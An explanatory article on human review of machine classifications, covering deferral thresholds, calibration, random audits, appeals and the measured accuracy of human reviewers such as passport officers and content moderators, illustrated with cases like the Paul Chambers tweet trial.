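# Human review of automated judgements: when machines hand hard cases to people

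## What human review of machine judgements is and where it came from

Human review is the practice of having a person check a machine's answer. A social network may have people review posts that software marks as abusive, and a school may have someone review an object that a camera system labels as a gun. The machine is usually a classifier, a program that sorts each case into one of a few classes, such as "threat" and "not a threat". Its label for a case is an *automated judgement*, and a label signalling that the case may need action is a *flag*. Many classifiers also produce a *confidence score*, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Sending a case to a person instead of letting the machine decide it is called *deferral*, and a service can use the confidence score or some other rule to choose which cases to defer.

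### Why some cases defeat a classifier

In January 2010 Paul Chambers, a 26-year-old finance supervisor, heard that bad weather had closed the English airport he was soon due to fly from. He tweeted that it had a week and a bit to sort itself out, "otherwise I am blowing the airport sky high!!" A magistrates' court convicted him of sending a menacing message. The Crown Court upheld the conviction, and its judge thought that the words "speak for themselves" (Davis, 2010, *Paul Chambers loses appeal in Twitter joke trial*). In *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), three High Court judges found no menace in the message and allowed his appeal.

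The High Court based its decision mostly on facts outside the tweet's wording. Chambers had posted it to some 600 followers and had not sent it to the airport. His account carried his own name and photograph, which would be unusual for a bomber. None of his followers seems to have been alarmed by it. An airport manager found the tweet five days later, while searching at home, and his superior graded it "non-credible". A classifier that takes only the text as input has none of this information. An engineer could add some of it, such as the sender's name and the audience, but not the readers' reactions, because nobody had read the tweet when Chambers posted it.

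The speaker's position can also change the answer. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, had people check 30,000 posts for violent threats. Under their rules, a call for the United States to invade Canada could count if the president posted it, but not if an ordinary user did, because an ordinary user does not command an army. The answer can depend on earlier messages too. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes messages to its chatbot ChatGPT that look harmless individually but form a worrying pattern over a long conversation.

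More context does not always settle the matter, because people with the same material still disagree. In the study by Chen and colleagues, three coders read each post after training together until they agreed on how to apply the rules. At least two of the three labelled 243 posts violent, and the coders split on 676. They differed over implied threats, the likelihood of harm, satire, and hypotheticals such as "if this happens, people should do that". They agreed on almost 98% of posts, but nearly all of those were plainly harmless. Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the splits all concerned whether a post was violent, as the coders' reasons suggest, then on at least 433 posts one coder labelled the post violent and the other two did not.

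Some of this disagreement is surely carelessness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two sources of disagreement: people may hold different views of what the right label is, or they may apply their own view inconsistently. Designers of a review step can reduce inconsistency with rest breaks and clearer instructions, but these will not make two reviewers find the same things funny. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) gives examples of material that people read differently, including sarcasm, phrases that one group accepts and another finds offensive, and memes, which combine an image with text. Adding more readers does not necessarily produce agreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings.

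*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tries to distinguish careless labelling from real disagreement. It uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three paid online workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified the label. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. When one worker chose "hate speech" and another chose "offensive", the two had usually highlighted overlapping words, and sometimes exactly the same ones. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for that overlap, though the researchers concede that they cannot rule out noise because each post had only three workers.

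Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers. Each was right on about 80% of the posts the workers had agreed on, but on only 55 to 58% of the disputed ones. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because the "right" label for a disputed post is usually whatever two of three people chose, and a classifier that gives the third person's label counts as wrong. The confidence scores are more of a worry for review. When the classifier trained in the standard way erred on posts disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive", its confidence still averaged 0.71, so a service that sent only low-confidence cases to people could miss many of these errors. The result covers one dataset and one family of small language models, and larger systems may behave differently.

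### Four places for a person

A person can enter the process at four points, and the choice determines which mistakes the person has any chance of catching.

In the most cautious arrangement, a person must approve the software's answer before it takes effect. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera of Amazon described an early commercial case in ACM Queue. Software picked several candidate photographs of each business for an online street directory, and a person chose the best. This arrangement works where every case deserves human review or where there are few enough cases to review them all, but it cannot work for a service that handles a million messages a day.

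Such services usually have people review cases that a machine has already flagged. At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then read it with the surrounding messages. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case up for closer investigation. An *override* is a reviewer's rejection of the machine's answer. A *false alarm* is a harmless case that the machine flags or that a reviewer confirms as harmful. A *miss* is a harmful case that the machine does not flag, or that it flags and a reviewer then dismisses. Review after a flag can correct the machine's false alarms, but not its failures to flag harmful cases, because reviewers never see those cases.

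A case from Canada shows how much can still depend on people after a machine flags an account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had detected the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025. Police allege that she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge the following February. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the rules and whether it warranted a referral to the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but made no referral, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police before management decided against it.

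The automated flag worked and people reviewed the account, so the dispute was over the threshold for referring an account to the police. O'Leary added that the company would refer the same account today under its revised criteria, but that judgement was made with knowledge of the shooting. A looser standard also sends the police to more people like Chambers, and the letter includes no estimate of how many. O'Leary also disclosed a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public.

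In an appeal, someone affected by a decision complains after it has taken effect, and a person reviews it. OpenAI lets users appeal account bans. Appeals mostly correct false alarms, because someone whose threat went unnoticed has no reason to complain. They are also slow. Chambers won his two and a half years after the tweet.

In a random audit, people read a sample drawn from all cases, whether or not the machine flagged them. It is the only one of the four suited to estimating how many harmful cases the machine misses. The study by Chen and colleagues comes close to an audit, since its coders read posts that no classifier had selected. In describing its process, OpenAI mentions flags, escalation and appeals, but no random audit.

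Audits test the machine, but an organisation can also test its reviewers by placing a *seeded case*, one with a known answer, in their queue to see whether they notice it. One reason to test them is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A review step that approves the machine's answers without judging them is called a *rubber stamp*.

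### Mechanical Turk, VizWiz and CamFind

The commercial history of human review begins at Amazon, which around 2000 had tens of thousands of duplicate product pages on its site. Its engineers tried to write a program to remove them but, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, gave up and called the problem "insurmountable". People could spot a duplicate at a glance, but the job needed a great many people. A manager, Venky Harinarayan, devised a "hybrid machine/human computing arrangement", in which a central computer split the work into small pieces, sent them over the internet to scattered workers and collected the answers.

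On 2 November 2005, Amazon opened the system to other companies as Amazon Mechanical Turk (Amazon, 2005). The name came from an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a human player hidden inside. In its announcement, Amazon described reversing the usual roles of people and computers, so that a program would send a task to a person, who would return the result. Amazon called this "Artificial Artificial Intelligence".

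The joke was also a fair description of the engineering. As Barr and Cabrera explained in ACM Queue, a program could send a request to Mechanical Turk much as it would call any other remote service. A programmer could send the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" to five workers and accept the answer once three agreed. When no answer won out, the question was often ambiguous, so even in this early design disagreement gave information about the case as well as about the workers. Barr and Cabrera already listed comparing two photographs of faces as a use. *Crowd review* means asking several people outside an organisation's trained staff, whether paid or volunteer, to judge a case.

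Researchers soon built assistants on top of this labour. *VizWiz* (2010), by Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, presented a system in which a blind person took a photograph with a phone, spoke a question about it and heard answers from Mechanical Turk workers. Eleven blind users asked 82 questions in a field trial. The first answer was correct for 71 of them, and every question had a correct answer by the third. The researchers counted "this image is too blurry" as correct when it was true, which is reasonable but raises the figure a little, because only 55 of the questions could be answered from the photographs. The first answer took 133 seconds on average to arrive, and a question cost about seven cents. Three workers gave different answers to one question about an oven's temperature setting, replying 425, 400 and 450 degrees.

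VizWiz openly used human workers, and its users adapted to them. One user sent a photograph showing two pillows and asked for the colour of "this neck pillow", relying on the worker to know which was meant. But Kaur, Gordon and colleagues warned in *CrowdMask* (2017) that users can easily mistake crowd-powered systems for automated ones, and so may send strangers things they would rather keep private.

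Some companies had little interest in correcting the mistake. CamFind was a phone app that identified whatever the user photographed. Time reported that the app ran each image through a range of computer vision algorithms and sent it to a person if these failed, which is a textbook case of deferral. But in a 2021 column carried by the Taipei Times, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg wrote that CamFind's cofounder had confirmed to her that in 2015 the app mostly used contract workers in the Philippines, who typed what they saw. In a 2015 press release, the company had praised its "deep learning technology" without mentioning these workers.

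These two accounts do not strictly contradict each other. A system that sends one case in a hundred to people can have the same design as one that sends most of them, and outsiders seldom see the share. In her column, Olson lists other services in which people secretly did the work credited to software, from transcribing receipts to setting up calendar appointments, and notes that companies often describe such work as "validation" or "oversight". Those words are accurate when a person checks an answer that the machine could have produced alone, but at CamFind people were mostly producing the answers themselves.

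### An example to calculate with

Suppose that a service scans 1,000,000 messages a day for threats, and that 1,000 of them are real. The numbers in this example are invented. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are truly harmful, is then 0.1%. Real rates can be this low. Chen and colleagues found violent threats in 0.12% of the posts they took from Reddit, which moderates its forums, and in 1.56% of those from Parler, which moderated much less.

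The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 threats and 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages. One reviewer then reads each flagged message, with the work split among several people because there are too many messages for one person to read in a day. The reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged threats and wrongly confirm 5% of the flagged harmless messages.

| | Real threats | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
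| Service scans | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Classifier flags | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Reviewer confirms | 810 | about 500 | about 1,310 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged or confirmed cases that are truly harmful. For the classifier's flags it is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, so eleven in twelve flags are wrong, even though the classifier labels 99% of all messages correctly. Harmless messages outnumber threats by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces far more flags than the threats do. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

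The reviewer raises precision to about 62%, a large gain, but also dismisses 90 real threats, so misses rise from 100 to 190. The example assumes that each message either is or is not a threat, so that the reviewer's decisions can be scored as right or wrong, but the judges in the Chambers case could not agree on whether a single tweet was a threat.

The 989,110 messages that the classifier did not flag include 100 that it should have flagged. An auditor picking unflagged messages at random would have to read nearly 9,900, on average, to find one of the 100.

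## Deciding which cases go to a person

Most rules for choosing which cases people review are based on the machine's confidence score. Cases that score below a threshold go to a person, and the machine decides the rest. The threshold has to reflect how much harm mistakes do and how much work reviews take. Wherever it is set, the machine will get some of the cases above it wrong.

### Chow's rule

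Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the best confidence threshold in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining to answer carries a smaller penalty, c. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The machine should therefore decline whenever 1 − p exceeds c, or equivalently, whenever its confidence, p, is below 1 − c.

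*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes, where c is the penalty for declining to answer, as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong answer. With c at 0.2, a threat classifier would answer "threat" when the probability of a threat was above 0.8, "not a threat" when it was below 0.2, and decline in between. Raising c narrows this middle range, which disappears when c reaches 0.5, because the more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5. Engineers only need to know which side of each threshold a case falls on, since the classifier gives the same answer at a probability of 0.88 as at 0.96.

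### Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty, c, to every refusal. That suits a reviewer who is always right, or one who is wrong equally often on every kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the penalty for deferral into two parts, one for the reviewer's error and one, here called c, for consulting the reviewer. If the machine has a chance m of being wrong on a case and the reviewer a chance h, the expected penalty is m if the machine decides and h + c if the reviewer does, so the service should defer when m is greater than h + c.

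Suppose an organisation would pay for twenty reviews to prevent one error, which makes the review charge 0.05, and its reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. The threshold is then 0.15, so the service defers cases on which the machine's confidence is below 0.85. If the machine has a 12% chance of error, the reviewer is slightly more accurate, but not by enough to justify the charge. If that chance is 30%, deferral halves the expected cost. A perfect reviewer at the same price would lower the threshold to 0.05. Less accurate reviewers should therefore receive fewer cases, although an organisation worried about the quality of its decisions may be tempted to send them more.

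A designer can also weight the reviewer's errors differently from the machine's, as in the general cost formula of *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). Estimating the reviewer's error, h, is harder than adjusting the formula. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians who sorted patients' remote readings by urgency each regraded 20 of their own cases. They agreed with their earlier grades 75.8% of the time on average, but individual figures ranged from 55% to 95%, and a single value of h would hide this variation.

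### Calibration and confident mistakes

The threshold of 0.85 only makes sense if a score of 0.85 means an 85% chance of being right. Scores with this property are *calibrated*, so nine in ten cases that score 0.9 are right. To check calibration, engineers group past cases by score and compare each group's average score with the share of right answers in it. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

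Language models' confidence scores can differ widely from their actual accuracy. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked models to judge which of two machine-written texts people would prefer. On one benchmark, GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, agreed with people on 72% of comparisons, but its confidence scores were off by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was overconfident. On a second task, choosing between summaries, the researchers wanted 90% agreement with people, so they accepted every judgement with a confidence score of at least 0.9. Agreement reached 90% in only 42% of 1,000 random divisions of the data.

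Scores that are too high but still rank the cases well are easy to correct. Engineers check the scores against cases with known answers. If they need 85% accuracy and find that answers scored at 0.95 are right 85% of the time, they set the threshold at 0.95. No threshold will help if wrong answers score as high as right ones.

Even a well-calibrated classifier can make confident errors that no reviewer sees. If it scores a batch of messages 0.99 and is right about 99% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but when only scores below 0.85 go to review, no reviewer sees the 1% it gets wrong. In the message-scanning example, 99.99% of unflagged messages are harmless, so a well-calibrated classifier could be extremely confident about them and still miss 100 threats a day.

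Classifiers are most likely to make confident mistakes on cases unlike anything in their training data. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish between declining to classify a case because it is ambiguous and declining because it is novel. A joke about blowing up an airport is ambiguous, and a good classifier should give it a low confidence score. But when a classifier must choose between "threat" and "not a threat", it may pick one with high confidence even for a novel case, such as a threat in slang coined last month. Detecting novel cases requires a separate test of how far they are from the training data.

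### Training a machine to defer

A confidence threshold also takes no account of what the reviewer is good at. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A confidence rule would pass these to a doctor, which is a mistake if the doctor is even worse at them. Their alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the program on the errors of the final decision, whether the program or the doctor made it. The program then learns to keep cases it handles poorly if the doctor would handle them worse. They proved that this method reduces to a Chow-style rule when the reviewer's expected error is the same on every case. They tested it only with simulated reviewers, so how much it would gain with real doctors or judges remains unknown.

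Mozannar and Sontag showed that having a reviewer should change the classifier as well as the threshold. In their example, the data contain two groups, the reviewer is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag trained the two together by adding "defer" to the classifier's possible labels. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, their method scored 6.4 percentage points higher on average than a system that trained the parts separately and compared their confidence.

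The gain was smaller on photographs, where the researchers simulated a reviewer using labels from online workers. The jointly trained system got 96.3% of the images right and the separately trained one 95.1%, but the joint system deferred 48% of the images, compared with 21%. With the review charge of 0.05 used above, the joint system's average loss is about 0.061 per image and the separate system's is about 0.059, so the advantage disappears. Mozannar and Sontag trained for accuracy alone, and a system penalised for each review during training would presumably defer less.

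The researchers also tested deferral on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The classifier alone had a false alarm rate 23 percentage points higher on tweets in African-American English than on other tweets. The simulated reviewer was equally accurate on both groups and had a gap of only 3 points. When the researchers combined the two by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 45 points, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. With a different simulated reviewer, who made more errors on tweets not in African-American English, the gap fell to 15 points. Adding a fair reviewer can make the whole system less fair, so a service has to measure false alarms by group in the final decisions.

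### When reviewers' time is limited

All these rules assume that a reviewer is available whenever review is worthwhile. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum number of cases for each reviewer in each batch, such as a day's work, because a workload that balances over a month can still be impossible on a given day. Under a cap, a sensible service ranks cases by how much review would reduce the chance of error and sends only as many from the top of the list as the cap allows, since sending more would just create a backlog. If review cuts the chance of error by 0.20 on the last case that fits under the day's cap, the effective review charge is 0.20, whatever the reviewer earns.

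Reviewers' accuracy can also change during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as dependent on the number of cases the reviewer has already judged, and sets both lower and upper limits on human work. If a reviewer's chance of error rises from 0.10 to 0.20 by late afternoon, the threshold in the example should rise from 0.15 to 0.25.

Most systems that assign cases to reviewers learn each reviewer's strengths from old records. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that instead updates its estimates as cases arrive, while keeping each reviewer's long-run workload within limits. This requires knowing which answers were right, and a service that scans messages for threats often never finds out whether a message was serious.

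### Language models that pass cases on

In many current systems, a language model makes the first judgement. Jung and colleagues built one such system with a statistical guarantee, and their method has three parts.

One way to get a better confidence score is to show the model a few judgements by one person and ask it to judge the new case as that person would. This is done for each of five people, and if the five simulated judgements agree, confidence is high. On the benchmark mentioned above, this method cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 22 points to under 10.

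To set the threshold, they used 500 cases with human answers. They started at a very strict 0.999 and lowered it in steps, calculating at each one how high the true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be, given the small sample. They stopped before that figure passed the 10% they were willing to accept. When GPT-4-turbo was the only judge, choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on the sample, without allowing for sampling error, met the target in under half of the runs.

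A small, cheap model then judged each case first and passed the ones it was unsure of to stronger models. If the strongest model was also unsure, the system gave no answer. On the summaries, the full method met the 90% target in 90.8% of runs, above the guaranteed minimum of 90%, and answered 56% of the cases. Jung and colleagues did not send the remaining 44% to people, but a service with human reviewers would send them those cases.

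The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of human judges on new cases drawn from the same source as the 500. People who write threats can change their wording once they learn what the filter catches, so a service would need to keep collecting new labelled cases.

Disagreement between models can replace a confidence score. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system in which two agents built on language models extract data from clinical trial reports, and a person checks the table entries on which they differ. These were 15.6% of the entries and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of randomly chosen entries raised it to 93.0%. The figure for random review works out only if the reviewer corrects every error, so the real gain would be smaller.

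The other 60% of the errors were outside that queue. Many were in entries that both agents had left empty. When the researchers added those entries to the queue, accuracy reached 98.0%, but the person then had to check 63% of the table. When two models overlook the same fact, their answers match, just as they would if both were correct. Adding models can also increase disagreement. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), agents screened research papers and left those without a consensus to people, and more elaborate arrangements of agents made papers more likely to need human review.

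### Equal accuracy, unequal review

Two machines with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it.

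The reliability of the combined system is the average of the machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps and the reviewers' accuracy on the cases they review, weighted by the share of cases each handles. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used for setting thresholds and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Over the 375 test cases, that is 147 reviews for GPT-5.4 and 111 for Sonnet 5.

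Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. When one right answer and one wrong answer from the same system were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, where chance would give 50%. Under the formula, Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the cases it did not hand to a person, and GPT-5.4 on about 78%. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

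No clinician reviewed the deferred cases in this comparison, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would succeed on 90% of them. Both systems also overshot the target, reaching about 86% and 83%, because the researchers built in a safety margin and because a threshold can fall only between the confidence values that a system uses. The gaps between those values can affect the review load more than how well the system ranks its answers. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its answers better, but it needed review on 62% of cases, against 34% for MiniMax. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. An organisation choosing between systems should therefore compare their review loads on its own cases, at several reliability targets.

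### Weighing a missed threat against a false alarm

In the message-scanning example, a person reviews every flag. Under the rule with a review charge of 0.05, dismissing every flag unread would be better. Only 8.3% of the flagged messages are threats, so dismissing them all gives a loss of 0.083 per flagged message. Reviewers get 5.4% of the flags wrong, so reviewing them gives a loss of 0.104 once the charge is added. The rule produces this odd result because it gives a missed threat no more weight than a false alarm.

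Suppose instead that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and let p be the probability that a message is a threat. Measured in false alarms, dismissing the message unread has an expected loss of 20p, and confirming it unread has an expected loss of 1 − p. A reviewer dismisses 10% of threats and confirms 5% of harmless messages, and the review itself adds 0.05, so review has an expected loss of 0.05 + 2p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.10 + 1.95p. Review has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.6% and 30%. The average flagged message is in that range, but the average unflagged message, at 0.01%, is far below it.

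When the probability of a real threat is above 30%, these weights favour acting without human review, because reviewers would dismiss one real threat in ten. The service would then act against some people who are about twice as likely to be innocent as guilty. Anyone who finds that unacceptable, as most people would if the action were a call to the police, must give more weight to false alarms.

The same calculation shows when to loosen the classifier's threshold. Suppose a looser setting flags 950 of the 1,000 threats but raises the share of harmless messages flagged from 1% to 3%.

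| | Current setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to review | 10,890 | 30,920 |
| Threats confirmed | 810 | 855 |
| Harmless messages confirmed | about 500 | about 1,500 |
| Threats missed | 190 | 145 |

With the looser setting, reviewers read 20,030 more messages and find 45 more threats. If missing a threat is as bad as 20 false alarms, finding those 45 is as good as avoiding 900 false alarms. But the extra false alarms and reviews are together as bad as about 2,000 false alarms, so the looser setting is better only if a miss is worse than about 44 false alarms.

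### Random audits of unflagged cases

Adjusting the threshold cannot show how many threats the classifier fails to flag, and the number can be large. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but a problem had been flagged in only 31%. A person who waited for flags would have missed most of these failures. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages are approximate.

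The remedy is a random audit, which is slow when harm is rare. In the message-scanning example, an audit of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain about one threat, and more than a third of such audits would contain none. Even if auditors found no threats, there could still be nearly 300 unflagged threats a day, at 95% confidence. If they read 10,000 unflagged messages every day for 100 days, they would find about 100 threats and could estimate the daily number to within about a fifth.

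The auditors' mistakes are a bigger obstacle. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of harmless messages, as the reviewers do, they would report 500 false threats for every real one. Unflagged messages are probably easier to judge than flagged ones, but even an error rate of 0.1% would produce ten false reports for every true one. Anything an auditor marks as a threat therefore needs further checking, for instance by several reviewers.

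Missed threats are much easier to find among the flags that reviewers dismissed. Reviewers dismiss about 9,580 flags a day, and 90 of these are real threats, roughly one in 106, compared with one in 9,900 among the unflagged messages. But re-reading a sample of these flags tests the reviewers and does not help count the 100 unflagged threats.

Where errors are more common, a small audit can be informative. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes agents that find and read studies for a continually updated review of research. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three steps, which they called a sanity check, not a formal study. Even if they had found no errors in 30 papers, the true error rate could have been close to 10%. They also had another company's model draw and check random samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on which papers to screen in and 83% of those made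 after reading the papers in full. The full-text disagreements arose because the model could not open the text. Using another company's model lowers the risk of shared mistakes, but a person still has to decide which judgement is right when the models disagree.

### Appeals

An appeal can give a reviewer facts that the classifier never had, such as the calm reaction of Paul Chambers's followers, but it does little good if the second reviewer looks only at what the first one saw.

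Appeals also depend on the person affected. People cannot appeal a decision they never hear about, such as when a service reports them to the police or hides their post from others without telling them. Some who do hear of it will not know they can appeal, or will struggle with the language of the form. Others may fear that disputing an alleged threat will attract more attention, or may find it easier to open a new account. These obstacles probably affect some groups more than others. If the people who suffer the most false alarms are also the least likely to appeal, as could happen with the tweets in African-American English, appeals can widen the gap between groups.

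For the same reason, the number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. Suppose that a fifth of the 500 people wrongly accused each day appeal, along with a twentieth of the 810 rightly accused. The service receives about 140 appeals, and 71% of them deserve to succeed, although only 38% of its confirmations were wrong. Even if it decides every appeal correctly, 400 of the 500 mistakes remain. To estimate the total number of mistakes, including those nobody appeals, the service could draw confirmed cases at random and review them as though each person had appealed. A sample of 100 would contain about 38 mistakes.

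## How accurate human reviewers are on their own

The deferral formulas depend on the reviewer's error rate, which the worked examples set at 10% or less. Tests with known answers often find much higher error rates, even among people who do the job every day.

### Matching faces

Face matching is easy to score because identity records show the true answer. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested a check the Australian Passport Office uses to catch people applying under a second name. Software compares the applicant's photograph with a database of over a million and returns the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. In the test, each list had eight faces in random order, and half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

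The 24 passport officers who did this check as part of their work were right on 48.1% of the lists. A comparison group of 48 untrained people, mostly students, scored 47.6%. Everyone had 18 seconds per list. Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% and caught no frauds. Individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%, but those with more years in the job were no more accurate.

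Seven facial examiners, specialists who investigate suspected frauds, did much better, at 69.1%. They overlooked true matches about as often as the other groups but chose the wrong face less often. With so few examiners, and no record of how good they were before training, the study cannot show how much of their advantage came from training and how much from talent.

Part of the difficulty comes from the software, because a search of a million photographs turns up strangers who look very much like the applicant. In an earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers had the simpler task of comparing a photograph with the person in front of them. They still accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They were no more accurate than students, and experience again made no difference.

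Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, later gave the candidate-list test to seven *super-recognisers*, people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. The super-recognisers scored 76%, against 69% for the examiners in the 2015 study, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also used a 2018 proficiency test for forensic specialists, in which participants rated how strongly each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs suggested one person or two. Accuracy on this test is the chance that a random pair showing one person gets a higher same-person rating than a random pair showing two, so guessing would give 50%.

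| Group | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 106 | 76.2% |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 88.0% |
| Forensic examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
| Forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 19 | 97.4% |

Examiners and super-recognisers were about equally accurate, but examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, compared with 1.1 hours for super-recognisers. Many of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident claims that two different people were the same person, which examiners never made. Examiners answered "inconclusive" almost 10% of the time, while super-recognisers hardly ever did. A police force might reasonably use super-recognisers to search footage quickly, but their confident mistakes would be dangerous as evidence in court.

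An organisation that wants accurate reviewers should test candidates on the task itself, since years of service predict accuracy so poorly. It may need to test many people. Towler and colleagues screened 1,600 to recruit 24 of their super-recognisers.

### When real cases are rare

Half of the lists in the passport test contained a match, but real fraud is much rarer. White, Dunn and colleagues cite an estimate of one fraudulent application in 400. Officers check about 60 lists a day, so at that rate an officer would see a fraudulent application about every seven working days.

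People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in a simulated baggage search, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

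One cause is that people get used to answering "absent" after a long run of images without a target, and may do so before they have finished looking, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

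In the message-scanning example, about 8% of flagged messages are real threats, which is low enough for this effect to matter. If reviewers dismissed 30% of those threats instead of the assumed 10%, they would miss 270 a day, nearly three times as many as the classifier does.

The effect also weakens the case for a looser classifier threshold. The looser setting sent reviewers 950 threats instead of 900, but it also sent so many more harmless messages that the share of threats in the queue fell from 8% to 3%. The example assumed that reviewers missed 10% of threats at either setting, so they confirmed 45 more at the looser one. If they missed 15% there because threats were rarer, the gain would disappear, and they would still have nearly three times as many messages to read. An auditor looking for one threat in 9,900 unflagged messages would have an even harder task.

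Reading a short message is different from searching a cluttered X-ray image, so the effect may differ in size. But it also occurs in tasks other than searching. White, Dunn and colleagues cite laboratory studies of photo-ID checks in which people caught fewer impostors when impostors were rare.

### Attention over a shift

Reviewers' attention also drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and linked misses of the rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If they are right, telling reviewers to look harder will probably help less than giving them breaks or varied work.

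*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites studies in which accuracy on pairs of photos showing two different people fell considerably over a single long session, and others in which it fell under time pressure. A mistake on such a pair means accepting two people as one, which lets an impostor through at a border or points police to an innocent person in a search.

The drop in a moderator's accuracy between the first hour of a shift and the eighth is harder to estimate. The passport tests lasted less than an hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used brief signals that observers could miss by looking away. A reviewer's case, by contrast, usually stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. A service could measure the decline among its own moderators by comparing error rates on similar cases early and late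 in the shift.

### Moderators' error rates

Companies have no record they can check to see whether a post is hateful, so they measure moderators' errors by having someone else apply the same rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. These figures combine removals by people and by software.

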